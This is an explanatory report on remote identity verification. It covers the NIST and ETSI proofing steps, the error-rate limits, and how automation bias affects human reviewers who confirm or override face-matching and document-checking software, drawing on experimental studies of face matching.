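# Automation bias and overrides in human review of remote identity checks

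## How a remote identity check works and where people come in

A remote identity check is an online procedure that tests whether an identity document is genuine and whether the applicant is its holder. It replaces an in-person visit. The applicant photographs a driving licence or passport with a phone and takes a selfie, and software compares the two. Uses include bank accounts, government services, border crossings and loans (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*). Many services also employ reviewers, who examine an applicant's document, selfie or video and can decide or change the outcome. Standards also call them operators, proofing agents or registration officers. How much a reviewer can add depends on which cases they see and what errors the software tends to make.

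*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025; SP 800-63A-4), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an identity check into three steps. Resolution means collecting enough information to single out one person. Validation confirms that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and verification confirms that the applicant is the person the issuer gave it to. A provider can automate all three steps ("unattended" proofing) or connect the applicant by secure video to a trained agent ("attended" proofing). The guidelines are written for federal agencies, but other organisations may adopt them.

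### From the camera to the decision

When a woman applies for a bank account on her phone, for example, the software can show a reviewer a numerical score, a label or a reason code at each stage of the identity check. The label, such as pass or fail, comes from comparing the score with a threshold. The reason code is a short standard phrase for why the stage failed. Products differ in which of these they display.

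The applicant first photographs her licence. NIST's guidelines chapter *Identity Proofing Requirements* requires providers to capture the document live, so that the image comes from a card in front of the camera and not from an edited file. If glare hides the text, the software asks for another picture or records a failure with a code such as "image unreadable", which leaves a reviewer with the same poor image. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 products on matching selfies to documents, and some had trouble cropping the portrait out of the licence, according to *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. A reviewer who later sees only the words "no match" cannot tell whether the cropping failed or the selfie shows someone else.

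Document authentication follows. The software compares the barcode or machine-readable zone with the printed text and looks for signs of forgery, and the provider checks details such as name and date of birth against an outside record. The reviewer typically gets images of the card and a label, perhaps with a code indicating that the barcode and the printed date of birth differ. Some of a licence's security features, such as raised lettering, have to be checked by touch, so a person working from photographs has less evidence than a clerk at a counter.

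Next the phone records her face. Liveness detection, also called presentation attack detection, tests whether a living person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Active systems require her to do something, such as turn her head, while passive systems analyse the images without her help. Other controls check for injection, in which an attacker inserts forged images between the camera and the software that examines them. The reviewer may see a liveness score or label beside a still or a short clip.

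The software compares the selfie with the portrait on the licence, gives the pair a similarity score, and calls it a match if the score reaches a fixed threshold. The reviewer's evidence is closest to the software's at this stage, because the reviewer can look at the two pictures side by side. A score just under the threshold and a score far below it both produce "no match", so a reviewer who sees only the label cannot tell whether a case was close. The order of the steps varies. Biometric Update's *ETSI's identity proofing standard is becoming more crucial* lists face matching before the liveness checks in its outline of the standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

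Fraud signals come from data other than the pictures. NIST requires a check against death records and recommends several others, such as whether the phone number has recently moved to a new device and whether applications are arriving at an unusual rate. The reviewer sees these as risk flags and cannot confirm or refute them by looking at the applicant's face or licence. Providers may also compare an applicant's face with those on all existing accounts to find duplicates, but a person must confirm any match before the provider refuses the applicant, because the applicant may have a twin.

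The service then accepts her, rejects her or refers the case. Biometric Update's *Socure launches manual fallback for digital identity verification* describes one form of referral. The US company Socure gives its agents the uploaded documents, the reasons the automated check failed and its own fraud indicators, and they decide without a video call. Socure argues that agents should not have to judge documents in isolation. This is reasonable for the fraud indicators, which agents could not otherwise know, but the agents also learn the software's answer before forming their own.

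### Four jobs for a person

In many services, reviewers see only the fallback queue, which holds the cases that the automated check rejected or could not decide. Socure's agents work this way, and Biometric Update reported that the company expects fewer than 1 percent of people to need them. NIST's guidelines provide for a specialist, the trusted referee, who makes risk-based decisions for applicants who cannot pass the usual process. Reviewers who handle only these cases never see the applicants the software passed, so they cannot catch any impostors among them.

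In a hybrid check, software and a human reviewer both examine the evidence in every case before the decision, and the reviewer confirms or overrides the software's result. The European standard allows either a registration officer or automated biometrics to link the applicant to the document, and it includes hybrid checks among its methods of proofing, according to Biometric Update's *ETSI TS 119 461 certification security requirements for digital identity proofing*. The reviewer can catch wrong acceptances, but has to look at a very large number of cases in which nothing is wrong.

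A live video interview lets the reviewer ask for more evidence, which a file of images does not. The reviewer can tell the applicant to tilt the card or move a hand across their face. However, each interview takes up a reviewer's time, and the video feed can be forged.

In quality sampling, a reviewer checks a sample of finished cases, including those that passed automatically, to see whether the outcomes were right. If a service's other reviewers see only the fallback queue, this is the only time a person looks at applicants who were accepted automatically. Fatima and colleagues did something similar in their study, manually reviewing every transaction to keep fraudulent ones out of the results.

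### Error rates and their limits

Face comparison can fail in two ways. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly calls the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of one person with themselves that the software wrongly calls different people. To measure false matches, NIST explains in a set of slides, a tester assembles *N* pairs of photographs of different people, runs the software on each pair, counts the scores at or above the threshold *T*, and divides:

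False match rate at *T* = (different-person pairs scoring *T* or more) ÷ *N*

The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below *T*. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so a buyer learns little from a supplier who quotes only one of them.

For these errors, and for those of the document and liveness stages, NIST sets the following limits.

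| Error | What it counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| False match | Different people whom the software calls the same person | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match | One person whom the software calls two different people | 1 in 100 |
| Document false acceptance | Fraudulent documents that the software judges valid | 0.1 (1 in 10) |
| Document false rejection | Genuine documents that the software judges invalid | 0.1 (1 in 10) |
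| Accepted presentation attack | Attempts with a photograph, screen or mask that the system accepts | Below 0.07 (7 in 100) |

The limit for accepting a fraudulent document is a thousand times looser than the limit for a false match. The Homeland Security tests suggest that this reflects the state of the technology. The face-matching round had 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 products met all of the department's minimum thresholds, though three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine pairs. Document validation did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that five of seven systems accepted too many fraudulent documents and four rejected too many genuine ones. One system rejected over 97 percent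 of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 percent of fraudulent ones. Liveness detection fell in between. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only one of 12 passive systems met the department's threshold for stopping attacks, while three of six active systems did.

An applicant must pass every stage, so the errors add up. Fatima and colleagues had 3,991 people go through five commercial products on their own phones, and the products rejected between 10.5 and 53.1 percent of these genuine applicants. The lower figure is roughly what the NIST limits permit. If a product wrongly rejects 10 percent of genuine documents and then 1 percent of the remaining faces, it turns away 10.9 percent of genuine people before liveness detection has rejected anyone. Socure's forecast of under 1 percent is much lower, but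 it is a company's expectation about its own product. The study's participants also never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again after a failure, as a bank's customer would.

Wrongful rejections also affect some demographic groups more than others. One of the five products rejected Black participants and participants with darker skin at rates above the study's statistical margin. NIST allows a demographic group's biometric error rate to be at most 25 percent higher than the whole population's. A fallback queue will therefore tend to hold a disproportionate share of people from the groups that the software wrongly rejects more often.

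### What the fallback queue contains

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are impostors, each using a stranger's genuine document. Suppose also that face comparison performs exactly at the NIST limits and that no other stage rejects anyone.

Of the 99,900 genuine applicants, 999 (1 in 100) fail the comparison. Only 1 in 10,000 impostors passes, so practically all 100 impostors fail too. The fallback queue then holds about 1,099 cases, of which 999, or 91 percent, are genuine.

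A reviewer who approved every case in this queue without opening it would be right 91 percent of the time and would admit all 100 impostors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's work on its own, and it has to be reported with the share of impostors the reviewer stops. Adding the document stage makes genuine people an even larger share of the queue. If false rejections are at the limit for both documents and faces, about 10,900 genuine people fail, and the queue is 99 percent genuine even if all 100 impostors fail too.

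A reviewer in a hybrid check also sees the people whom the software passed. In the example with face comparison alone, the reviewer would meet one undetected impostor in about 10 million applicants, which would be too few to justify paying for the review. But that figure is based on a false match limit for ordinary strangers, and impostors have every reason to look like the person they claim to be.

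False matches are more common when the impostor and the document holder are similar in age, sex and ethnicity. Biometric Update reported that, on the median product in the Homeland Security test, demographically similar impostors produced 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 products kept the rate for such pairs at an acceptable level. NIST therefore advises testers to use such pairs. A rate of 11 in 10,000 is still low and would let through about one impostor in 900. Relatives, twins and deliberately chosen lookalikes are even harder to tell apart from the document holder, and the false match limit does not indicate how often they would pass.

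Forged documents have a larger effect. Face comparison can establish that the selfie and the portrait show the same person, but not that the portrait belongs on the document. If all 100 impostors in the illustration presented forgeries carrying their own photographs, the face stage would have no mismatch to detect, and a document stage at the NIST limit would accept 10 of them. A hybrid reviewer would then face 10 impostors among roughly 89,000 applicants the software had accepted, or about one in 8,900.

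NIST sets no numerical limit on how often detection tools may miss synthetic media (images or video that someone has generated or altered with software). It requires providers to test their tools and disclose the miss rates on request, and it warns that live capture and presentation attack detection together do not cover every attack that uses synthetic media. It also recommends manual review to supplement the automated analysis, a recommendation that assumes people notice some of what the software misses.

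### Automation bias and the two directions of override

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated result when checking the evidence oneself would have led to a better decision. The term came from cockpit research. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on four years of work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka separates two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a reviewer confirms a "match" although the two faces plainly differ. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not detect it, as when a reviewer overlooks an altered date of birth because no flag appeared.

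In the report's first experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. The students followed the bad advice 3.92 times on average, and only one of them never did.

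The students underrated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent, so blind trust does not explain this well. They also gave more correct responses with the aid than without it (88.67 out of 100 against 83.68). An aid can therefore raise overall accuracy and still lead people to make errors they would hardly ever make without it. Those errors may be the ones that matter in identity checks, because reviewers are mainly useful when the software is wrong.

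Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concluded that imperfect decision aids lead to both omission and commission errors. It also covers complacency, a related problem that occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The students in the simulator also had to operate a joystick, whereas a reviewer usually has one file open, so the size of the effect may not be the same in identity checks. Measuring it there would require experiments on reviewers.

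An override is a reviewer's decision against the software's result. The reviewer may clear an applicant whom the software rejected or refuse one whom it passed. In a fallback queue, which holds only rejected cases, the only possible override is to clear the applicant. Automation bias there leads reviewers to keep genuine people out, while knowing that nine in ten people in the queue are genuine inclines them to clear everyone. In a hybrid check, reviewers can also overturn an acceptance, but automation bias and the high share of genuine applicants both make them less likely to do so.

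## Three views of what the human reviewer is for

Regulators, companies and researchers disagree about what a reviewer should do with the software's result. Some want a person to confirm every decision, while others want people to handle only the cases the software cannot resolve. Critics of both arrangements argue that a reviewer who lacks the time, authority or evidence to disagree with the software protects nobody. Companies that sell one arrangement or the other make many of the arguments, so their claims need independent support.

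### A person should confirm the decision

The main argument for having a person review every case is that software recognises the kinds of fraud its developers trained it on, while forgers keep inventing new ones. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote in a 2022 report that "Algorithms cannot understand and detect new fraud on their own" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Attacks, countermeasures and pulses of blood in remote identity proofing*). ENISA added that people have to label new attacks so that developers can retrain the software.

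People could do that labelling by studying a sample of finished cases, so ENISA's argument does not by itself require a reviewer for every applicant. But a service that sampled one accepted case in 100 would, on average, let about 100 forgeries of a new type through before one appeared in the sample, whereas a reviewer who looks at every case might stop the first.

iDenfy, a company that sells identity checks, does review every case. The Paypers, a payments trade publication, reported in 2026 that iDenfy's staff compare the face with the document again and consider the risk signals for the applicant's country, even when the software has flagged nothing. The company argues that AI-only systems detect known patterns and that criminals now use generative AI to design attacks that evade them. It also concedes that purely manual review could not cope with the volume of applications, so the software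 goes first. iDenfy has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the reviewers' work. The Paypers' article draws on a company press release and gives no figure for the forgeries that reviewers caught after the software had missed them.

European rules require a human reviewer for some documents. ETSI (2025) lets a provider automate the whole check only if the applicant has a digital identity document, such as a passport with a machine-readable chip. For a photographed card, both software and a reviewer must examine the document to reach the higher of the standard's two levels of assurance. A reviewer alone can reach only the lower level. According to Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* (2025), the Italian provider Namirial follows this division, offering round-the-clock human review for physical documents and fully automating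 checks that use a chip or an existing electronic identity.

The European requirement therefore depends on how good the evidence is. A chip carries a digital signature from the issuing state, which software can verify, and a reviewer can't improve on that check. A photograph of a card has no such signature, and software that only just met NIST's limit would accept one forgery in 10.

Another argument for human confirmation is that someone must answer for the result. *Remote identity verification service providers* (2021), the industry rules from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, makes human operators responsible for delivering the verdict. Providers must tell applicants which country those operators work in, and must explain how a person can have a fraudulent identification cancelled or contest a wrongful refusal. At the lower of ANSSI's two assurance levels, a remote check must be as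 reliable as a face-to-face check by someone with general training in comparing faces and spotting altered documents. But no operator may pass a document whose chip has failed the software's authenticity check.

The argument from responsibility would hold even if reviewers did not improve accuracy. An applicant whom the service wrongly refuses needs a person who can look at the case again and change the outcome. However, that need is strongest for refusals, and it is not a reason for a person to confirm every acceptance too.

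### Software should decide, and people should take the rest

Supporters of automated decisions point out that people are bad at matching unfamiliar faces. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, cite error rates of about 10 to 20 percent with good photographs and above 30 percent with pictures closer to those in real use. Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem, since passport officers in one study they cite did no better on average than untrained people, with individual scores ranging from 57 to 95 percent. Many of the best face-matching systems outperform all but the very best people. Software also gives the same pair of photographs the same score throughout a night shift.

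Carragher and Hancock concluded from their own experiments that the human operator is "a limiting factor", because people who saw an accurate system's answer did worse than the system did alone. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the software decides a share *p* of cases correctly. A reviewer then overturns a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *w* of its right ones. The change in accuracy is:

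Gain = *c* × (1 − *p*) − *w* × *p*

The gain is positive only if *c* ÷ *w* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If the software is right 99 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. A reviewer who caught half of the software's errors would produce no net gain if they also overturned about one correct decision in 200.

If the software is right only 90 percent of the time, which is roughly what NIST's limits allow for document checks, the required ratio falls to nine, so the case for leaving the decision to software is stronger for faces than for photographed documents. The formula also gives every error equal weight, whereas a bank might be willing to turn away several genuine applicants to keep out one impostor.

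Airport passport gates divide the work this way. The gate opens if the traveller's face matches the photograph stored in the passport, and an officer deals with travellers whom the gate rejects or cannot process. Officers also monitor the gates because, as Carragher and Hancock acknowledge, even highly accurate software can make errors that are obvious to a person. An online service whose reviewers see only the fallback queue lacks that monitoring.

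Companies that sell automated checks extend the argument from faces to documents. IDMERIT's *Automated ID Authentication* argues that a reviewer who knows US passports well may have no experience of Latvian identity cards, whereas software can learn the documents of all 195 countries. It also claims that software is free of human implicit bias. The company's marketing coordinator wrote the article, which offers no measurements for either claim, and independent tests give reason to doubt both. Most document systems in the Homeland Security tests accepted too many forgeries, and Fatima and colleagues found racial disparities in one commercial product.

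Other companies argue that people cannot recognise synthetic media. iProov, which sells automated face verification, considers its kind of liveness detection more secure than a video call with an agent, because a fraudster can fake the call with generative AI and a forged document, according to Biometric Update's *Accessible face biometrics can boost financial inclusion, iProov argues*. Biometric Update's *Only 0.1% of people can tell a deepfake, says iProov* reports that when iProov later tested 2,000 consumers in the UK and the US, only 0.1 percent could accurately tell real images and video from fakes, although about 60 percent were confident that they could. In a February 2026 survey by Veriff, another identity-check company, people did barely better than chance and often mistook genuine videos for fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Veriff dares you to take the Deepfake Quiz*.

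Reviewers who made that last mistake would turn away genuine applicants as well as admit impostors. However, both companies tested the public, not trained reviewers. iProov's figure is a share of people, so it does not mean a reviewer would miss 99.9 percent of fakes. Neither result shows how well the companies' own software would have done on the same material.

### Review protects only under certain conditions

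Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, argues that adding a human step can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, by relying on that oversight, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and they help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

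The same thing could happen at a bank that buys weak document-checking software. The bank can tell its regulator that a person reviews every result. If that person just follows the software, the forgeries still get through, but the bank has less reason to replace the software and can blame the reviewer for each mistake. This would be a nominal review, which the service records as done although nobody meaningfully examined the evidence. It would also undermine the argument from responsibility, because the person who answers for the result had no real influence on it.

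Green has applied his criticism to companies as well as governments. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Berkman Klein Center, 2021) quotes an op-ed in which he and a co-author objected to presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as "an antidote to algorithmic harms". *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) reports his comment that the people overseeing decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging them anyway.

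He proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main check on an algorithm. An identity service, for example, might have to show before launch that its reviewers catch the software's errors.

Green's findings may not transfer fully to identity checks. Many government algorithms predict future behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which an official cannot verify from the file. A reviewer who compares a selfie with a portrait is judging a present fact and has both pictures on the screen. Errors should therefore be easier to spot, at least when the pictures are genuine.

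The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make a related criticism of the EU's AI Act in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They point out that the law requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, although working conditions outside the provider's control also cause it.

These criticisms suggest three conditions for a useful review of an identity check. Reviewers need enough time to examine the document and the face before they decide. They also need the authority to act on what they find, which some rules limit. For example, when a reviewer and the software compare faces in parallel and disagree, ETSI requires the provider to abort the check, so the reviewer can reject an applicant the software accepted but cannot approve one it rejected. Finally, reviewers need evidence that does not depend on the software's answer.

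The condition about evidence may be the hardest to meet. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, warn in *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* (2025) that injected deepfakes and digitally altered documents may deceive both people and software. They add that microprint, raised lettering and features that respond to ultraviolet light cannot be checked adequately on video. A reviewer who watches a convincing forged video has no better evidence than the software had, and more time would not necessarily help. The agencies recommend reading the document's chip wherever possible. Their warning is a problem for supporters of both universal review and automated decisions, because better evidence may improve the result more than changing who decides.

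### Where the predictions differ

The disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can help answer. Few of the people and companies involved have addressed all five, but their reasoning implies the following predictions.

| Question | If a person should confirm | If software should decide | If review needs the right conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers correct the software's errors? | Yes, especially with new kinds of forgery | Too rarely to make up for the correct decisions they overturn | Only with enough time, authority and independent evidence |
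| Does workload change this? | Yes, but a service can hire more reviewers | A little, though unhurried reviewers still do worse than the software | Yes, and heavy quotas make reviews nominal |
| Do override rules direct discretion well? | Yes, if trained reviewers can consult specialists | Only if they keep overrides rare | Only if disagreeing is as easy for the reviewer as agreeing |
| Do records show real review? | Yes, because they name who decided and why | They matter mainly for the fallback queue | Often not, because a nominal review can leave a complete record |
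| Does better design close the gap? | Yes, by helping reviewers see what the software missed | Less than better software would | Partly, if reviewers can reach their own judgement |

To settle the question about errors, a test has to count both the software errors that reviewers correct and the correct decisions they overturn. It needs separate counts for faces and documents, because a reviewer might well make the face comparison less accurate while improving the document check.

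Evidence on workload would help show whether reviewers miss the software's errors because of limited human ability or because of poor working conditions. The case for automation is stronger if reviewers miss most of these errors even with plenty of time. If they catch many when unhurried but few under a quota, the quota is mainly to blame, and the service can change it.

Override rules can have unintended effects. ANSSI requires an alert to a fraud specialist when an operator passes a photographed document that the software failed. Supporters of human confirmation would expect this to discourage careless approvals. By Green's argument, operators could also learn to agree with the software to avoid scrutiny. The records would look much the same whether an operator examined the document or merely deferred to the software, because the operator would leave a name, a time and a refusal either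 way.

Carragher and Hancock cite evidence against the view that people have nothing to add. When researchers averaged people's judgements with the software's, the combination could be more accurate than either alone. The people in those studies, unlike Socure's agents, judged the faces without first seeing the software's answer.

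## Whether reviewers catch the face-matching system's errors

A reviewer who sees the software's answer can improve on it only by recognising when it is wrong. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by showing them pairs of photographs and asking whether each pair shows one person or two. In most of the experiments below, participants also saw an answer from a real or simulated face-matching system for each pair, and usually some of those answers were wrong.

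### How well people match faces on their own

Participants in Carragher and Hancock's five experiments averaged 74 to 78 percent correct without help. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, because the test had equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. The photographs came from different days and uncontrolled settings, and people and older algorithms had found the pairs difficult. A recent research system got all 168 pairs right.

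Working with faces does not reliably make people better at matching them. In a 2014 study by White and colleagues, the passport officers mentioned earlier did no better on average than untrained people. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites similar results for notaries and supermarket cashiers, but also a German study in which passport officers beat novices. The officers with longer service scored worse, however, so initial training may explain their advantage better than practice does. Forensic facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with exceptional face-matching ability, are reliably better than average.

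Searching for duplicate accounts is harder, because the reviewer has to compare the applicant with several similar faces. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 study in which a commercial system picked the eight faces most like a target from a database of millions. Participants were correct 45 percent of the time, both when the target was among the eight and when the right answer was to reject them all. Passport staff who used such software every day also made errors on more than half of the trials. NIST's rule that a person must confirm any duplicate therefore protects a twin or a lookalike only if the reviewer can tell the faces apart.

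### Sensitivity and criterion

An accuracy score combines a person's ability to tell faces apart with their readiness to answer "same". Signal detection theory separates the two. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin explain how the theory applies to faces in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). Each pair of faces gives the observer some impression of similarity, and the observer answers "same" if that impression exceeds an internal threshold, called the criterion, which works much like the threshold in face-matching software.

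Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs to which someone answers "same", and *F* the share of different-person pairs to which they also answer "same". *F* is the person's own false match rate. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*) are then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

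*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means the person is guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive *c* means the person leans towards answering "different", and a negative *c* means they lean towards "same".

Suppose a reviewer starts with *H* = 0.84 and *F* = 0.16, which gives a *d′* of 1.99 and a *c* of 0. Some months later the rates are 0.93 and 0.31, which gives a *d′* of 1.97 and a *c* of −0.49. The reviewer can tell faces apart almost as well as before but now accepts 31 percent of impostors instead of 16 percent.

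The reviewer's overall accuracy may not reveal this. If half the applicants were impostors, accuracy would fall from 84 to 81 percent. If only one in 10 were impostors, it would rise from 84 to 91 percent, and a manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the reviewer had improved.

The formulas also show why a hybrid check is hard for reviewers. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the group that later received help had a *d′* of 1.67 when working alone. Suppose a reviewer with this sensitivity may wrongly refuse only 1 in 100 genuine applicants, which is NIST's limit for software. Then *H* is 0.99, *z*(*F*) is 2.33 − 1.67 = 0.66, and *F* is about 0.75, so the reviewer would accept about three-quarters of the impostors. This calculation assumes that impressions of similarity follow normal curves with equal spread, and the *d′* comes from a test with difficult photographs.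 A reviewer would do better with easier pairs, but impostors who have already passed the software are unlikely to be easy to spot.

### How a label changes people's answers

Howard and colleagues recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who failed a check with celebrity faces. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the faces belonged to different people to absolutely certain that they belonged to the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to another human. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels carried no information about the correct answer.

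The volunteers' answers still shifted towards the labels. With a "same" label, they accepted 72 percent of same-person pairs and 25 percent of different-person pairs as matches. With a "different" label, they accepted 66 and 17 percent. The criterion, which is higher when people are more reluctant to answer "same", rose clearly from 0.05 with the "same" label to 0.27 with the "different" label. Sensitivity, which measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, was 1.24 and 1.38, with overlapping margins of error. The labels apparently changed how much similarity people required before answering "same", but did not stop them from examining the faces.

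The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18 percent) than a computer's (8 percent). A second reviewer who sees a colleague's verdict may therefore be biased in the same way as one who sees the software's.

These figures suggest roughly what could happen in the fallback queue from the earlier example, where the software has rejected 999 genuine applicants and 100 impostors. Reviewers who behaved like the volunteers under a "different" label would clear about 659 of the genuine applicants and refuse the other 340. They would also admit 17 impostors the software had rejected. A bank might well accept that trade-off, but it should not count the review as an additional barrier to fraud. Howard and colleagues selected hard pairs, so real reviewers might make fewer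 errors of both kinds.

An earlier experiment tested whether people can ignore the labels. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed 30 students 210 pairs, of which only 15 were different people. The labels were right on 60 percent of the pairs, wrong on 20 percent and "unresolved" on the rest. The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to disregard all of them. The students' accuracy followed the labels anyway:

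| Label | Accuracy on same-person pairs | Accuracy on different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 69% |
| Unresolved | 76% | 63% |
| Wrong | 72% | 61% |

The gap between correct and wrong labels was statistically reliable, but the gaps between "unresolved" and the other two were not, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from helpful labels and how much from misleading ones. Each student also saw only three different-person pairs with a wrong label. In two further experiments, Fysh and Bindemann changed the instructions, and in one they asked students to check whether the labels were accurate. Students' accuracy again fell when the labels were wrong.

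Wrong labels mislead professionals too. Ng's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, compared 28 people who matched faces professionally, most of them forensic facial examiners, with 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Everyone judged 40 pairs, saw a label that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. With correct labels, the professionals were right on 95.4 percent of pairs and the novices on 87.5 percent. With wrong labels, the figures were 71.8 and 68.2 percent, and the professionals' advantage was no longer statistically reliable. Both groups rated the wrong labels as less trustworthy than the correct ones, but were still less accurate when the label was wrong.

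Ng found a loss of sensitivity, whereas Howard and colleagues found a shift in criterion. In Ng's study, the professionals' *d′* fell from 2.93 with correct labels to 1.21 with wrong ones, while their criterion hardly changed. The findings may differ because the two studies grouped the answers differently. Howard and colleagues compared pairs labelled "same" with pairs labelled "different", while Ng compared correctly labelled pairs with wrongly labelled ones. Wrong labels make people reject more same-person pairs and accept more different-person pairs, so *H* falls, *F* rises and *d′* drops, even if people can tell the faces apart just as well.

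Howard and colleagues' published rates show the same pattern when sorted in Ng's way. With correct labels, the hit rate (*H*) is 0.72 and the false-alarm rate (*F*) is 0.17, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.54. With wrong labels, the rates are 0.66 and 0.25 and *d′* falls to 1.09, while response bias (*c*) moves only from 0.19 to 0.13. The much larger drop in *d′* in Ng indicates a stronger effect, but does not necessarily mean that the professionals stopped examining the photographs.

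### Missed errors and overturned correct answers

Carragher and Hancock tested most of their participants both with and without a system's answers, which neither Howard and colleagues nor Fysh and Bindemann had done. They also simulated a more accurate system, as the imaginary ones in those two studies were far less accurate than real ones. Across five experiments, 608 members of the British public judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84. For the second set, most also saw the simulated system's answers, while control groups again received no help. The real system behind the simulation had made no errors, so the researchers created some. In the first four experiments, they reversed its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold, where a real system would be most likely to go wrong.

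| System's accuracy | What the participants saw or knew | Their accuracy alone | Their accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | "Same" or "different" | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | The same, with a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | The system's exact accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Only that it was right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | The system's exact accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
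| 54.8% | Only that it was right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |

An accurate system improved participants' performance by about 7 to 10 percentage points, but in every case the system alone would have done better than the participants using it. The comparison with the system alone is the relevant one when deciding whether to add a reviewer to an accurate face matcher.

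The shortfall came from two opposite mistakes. Automation bias leads to over-reliance, which means following the system when it is wrong. Under-reliance means overturning it when it is right. In the first experiment, the system was wrong on only two of the 84 pairs, while the participants who saw its answers were wrong on about 14. Even if they missed both of the system's errors, they must have overturned around 12 correct answers, or one in seven. A participant who caught both errors would still have done worse than the system by overturning three correct answers.

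The same data show that participants relied too much on the system. Compared with unaided judgements, accuracy fell by 5 points when the system wrongly labelled a same-person pair "different", and by 15 points when it wrongly labelled a different-person pair "same", the error a hybrid reviewer is meant to catch. These averages cover only four pairs of photographs, so their exact size is uncertain, but participants clearly had trouble telling which answers to doubt.

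A simple model explains how people can trust a system too much and too little at once. Suppose someone adopts the system's answer on a share *q* of pairs, whether or not it is right, and uses their own judgement on the rest. If the system is right on a share *p* of pairs and the person on a share *a*, then:

Accuracy = *q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × *a*

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the better of the two. The first experiment's results fit a *q* of about 0.36. A higher *q* would have raised overall accuracy, but the participants would then have caught fewer of the system's errors. To outperform the system, they had to rely on it less for the pairs it got wrong. They varied their reliance somewhat, following the labels more on pairs that people find hard, but those pairs can be easy for the system.

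Encouragingly, Carragher and Hancock also found that the system that was right only 54.8 percent of the time did not make people significantly worse, even when they had not learned how poor it was. They seem to have noticed its mistakes and discounted its advice. The labels also did not shift their criterion relative to the control groups, but the system answered "same" and "different" equally often, so any pull toward one answer would have offset the pull toward the other.

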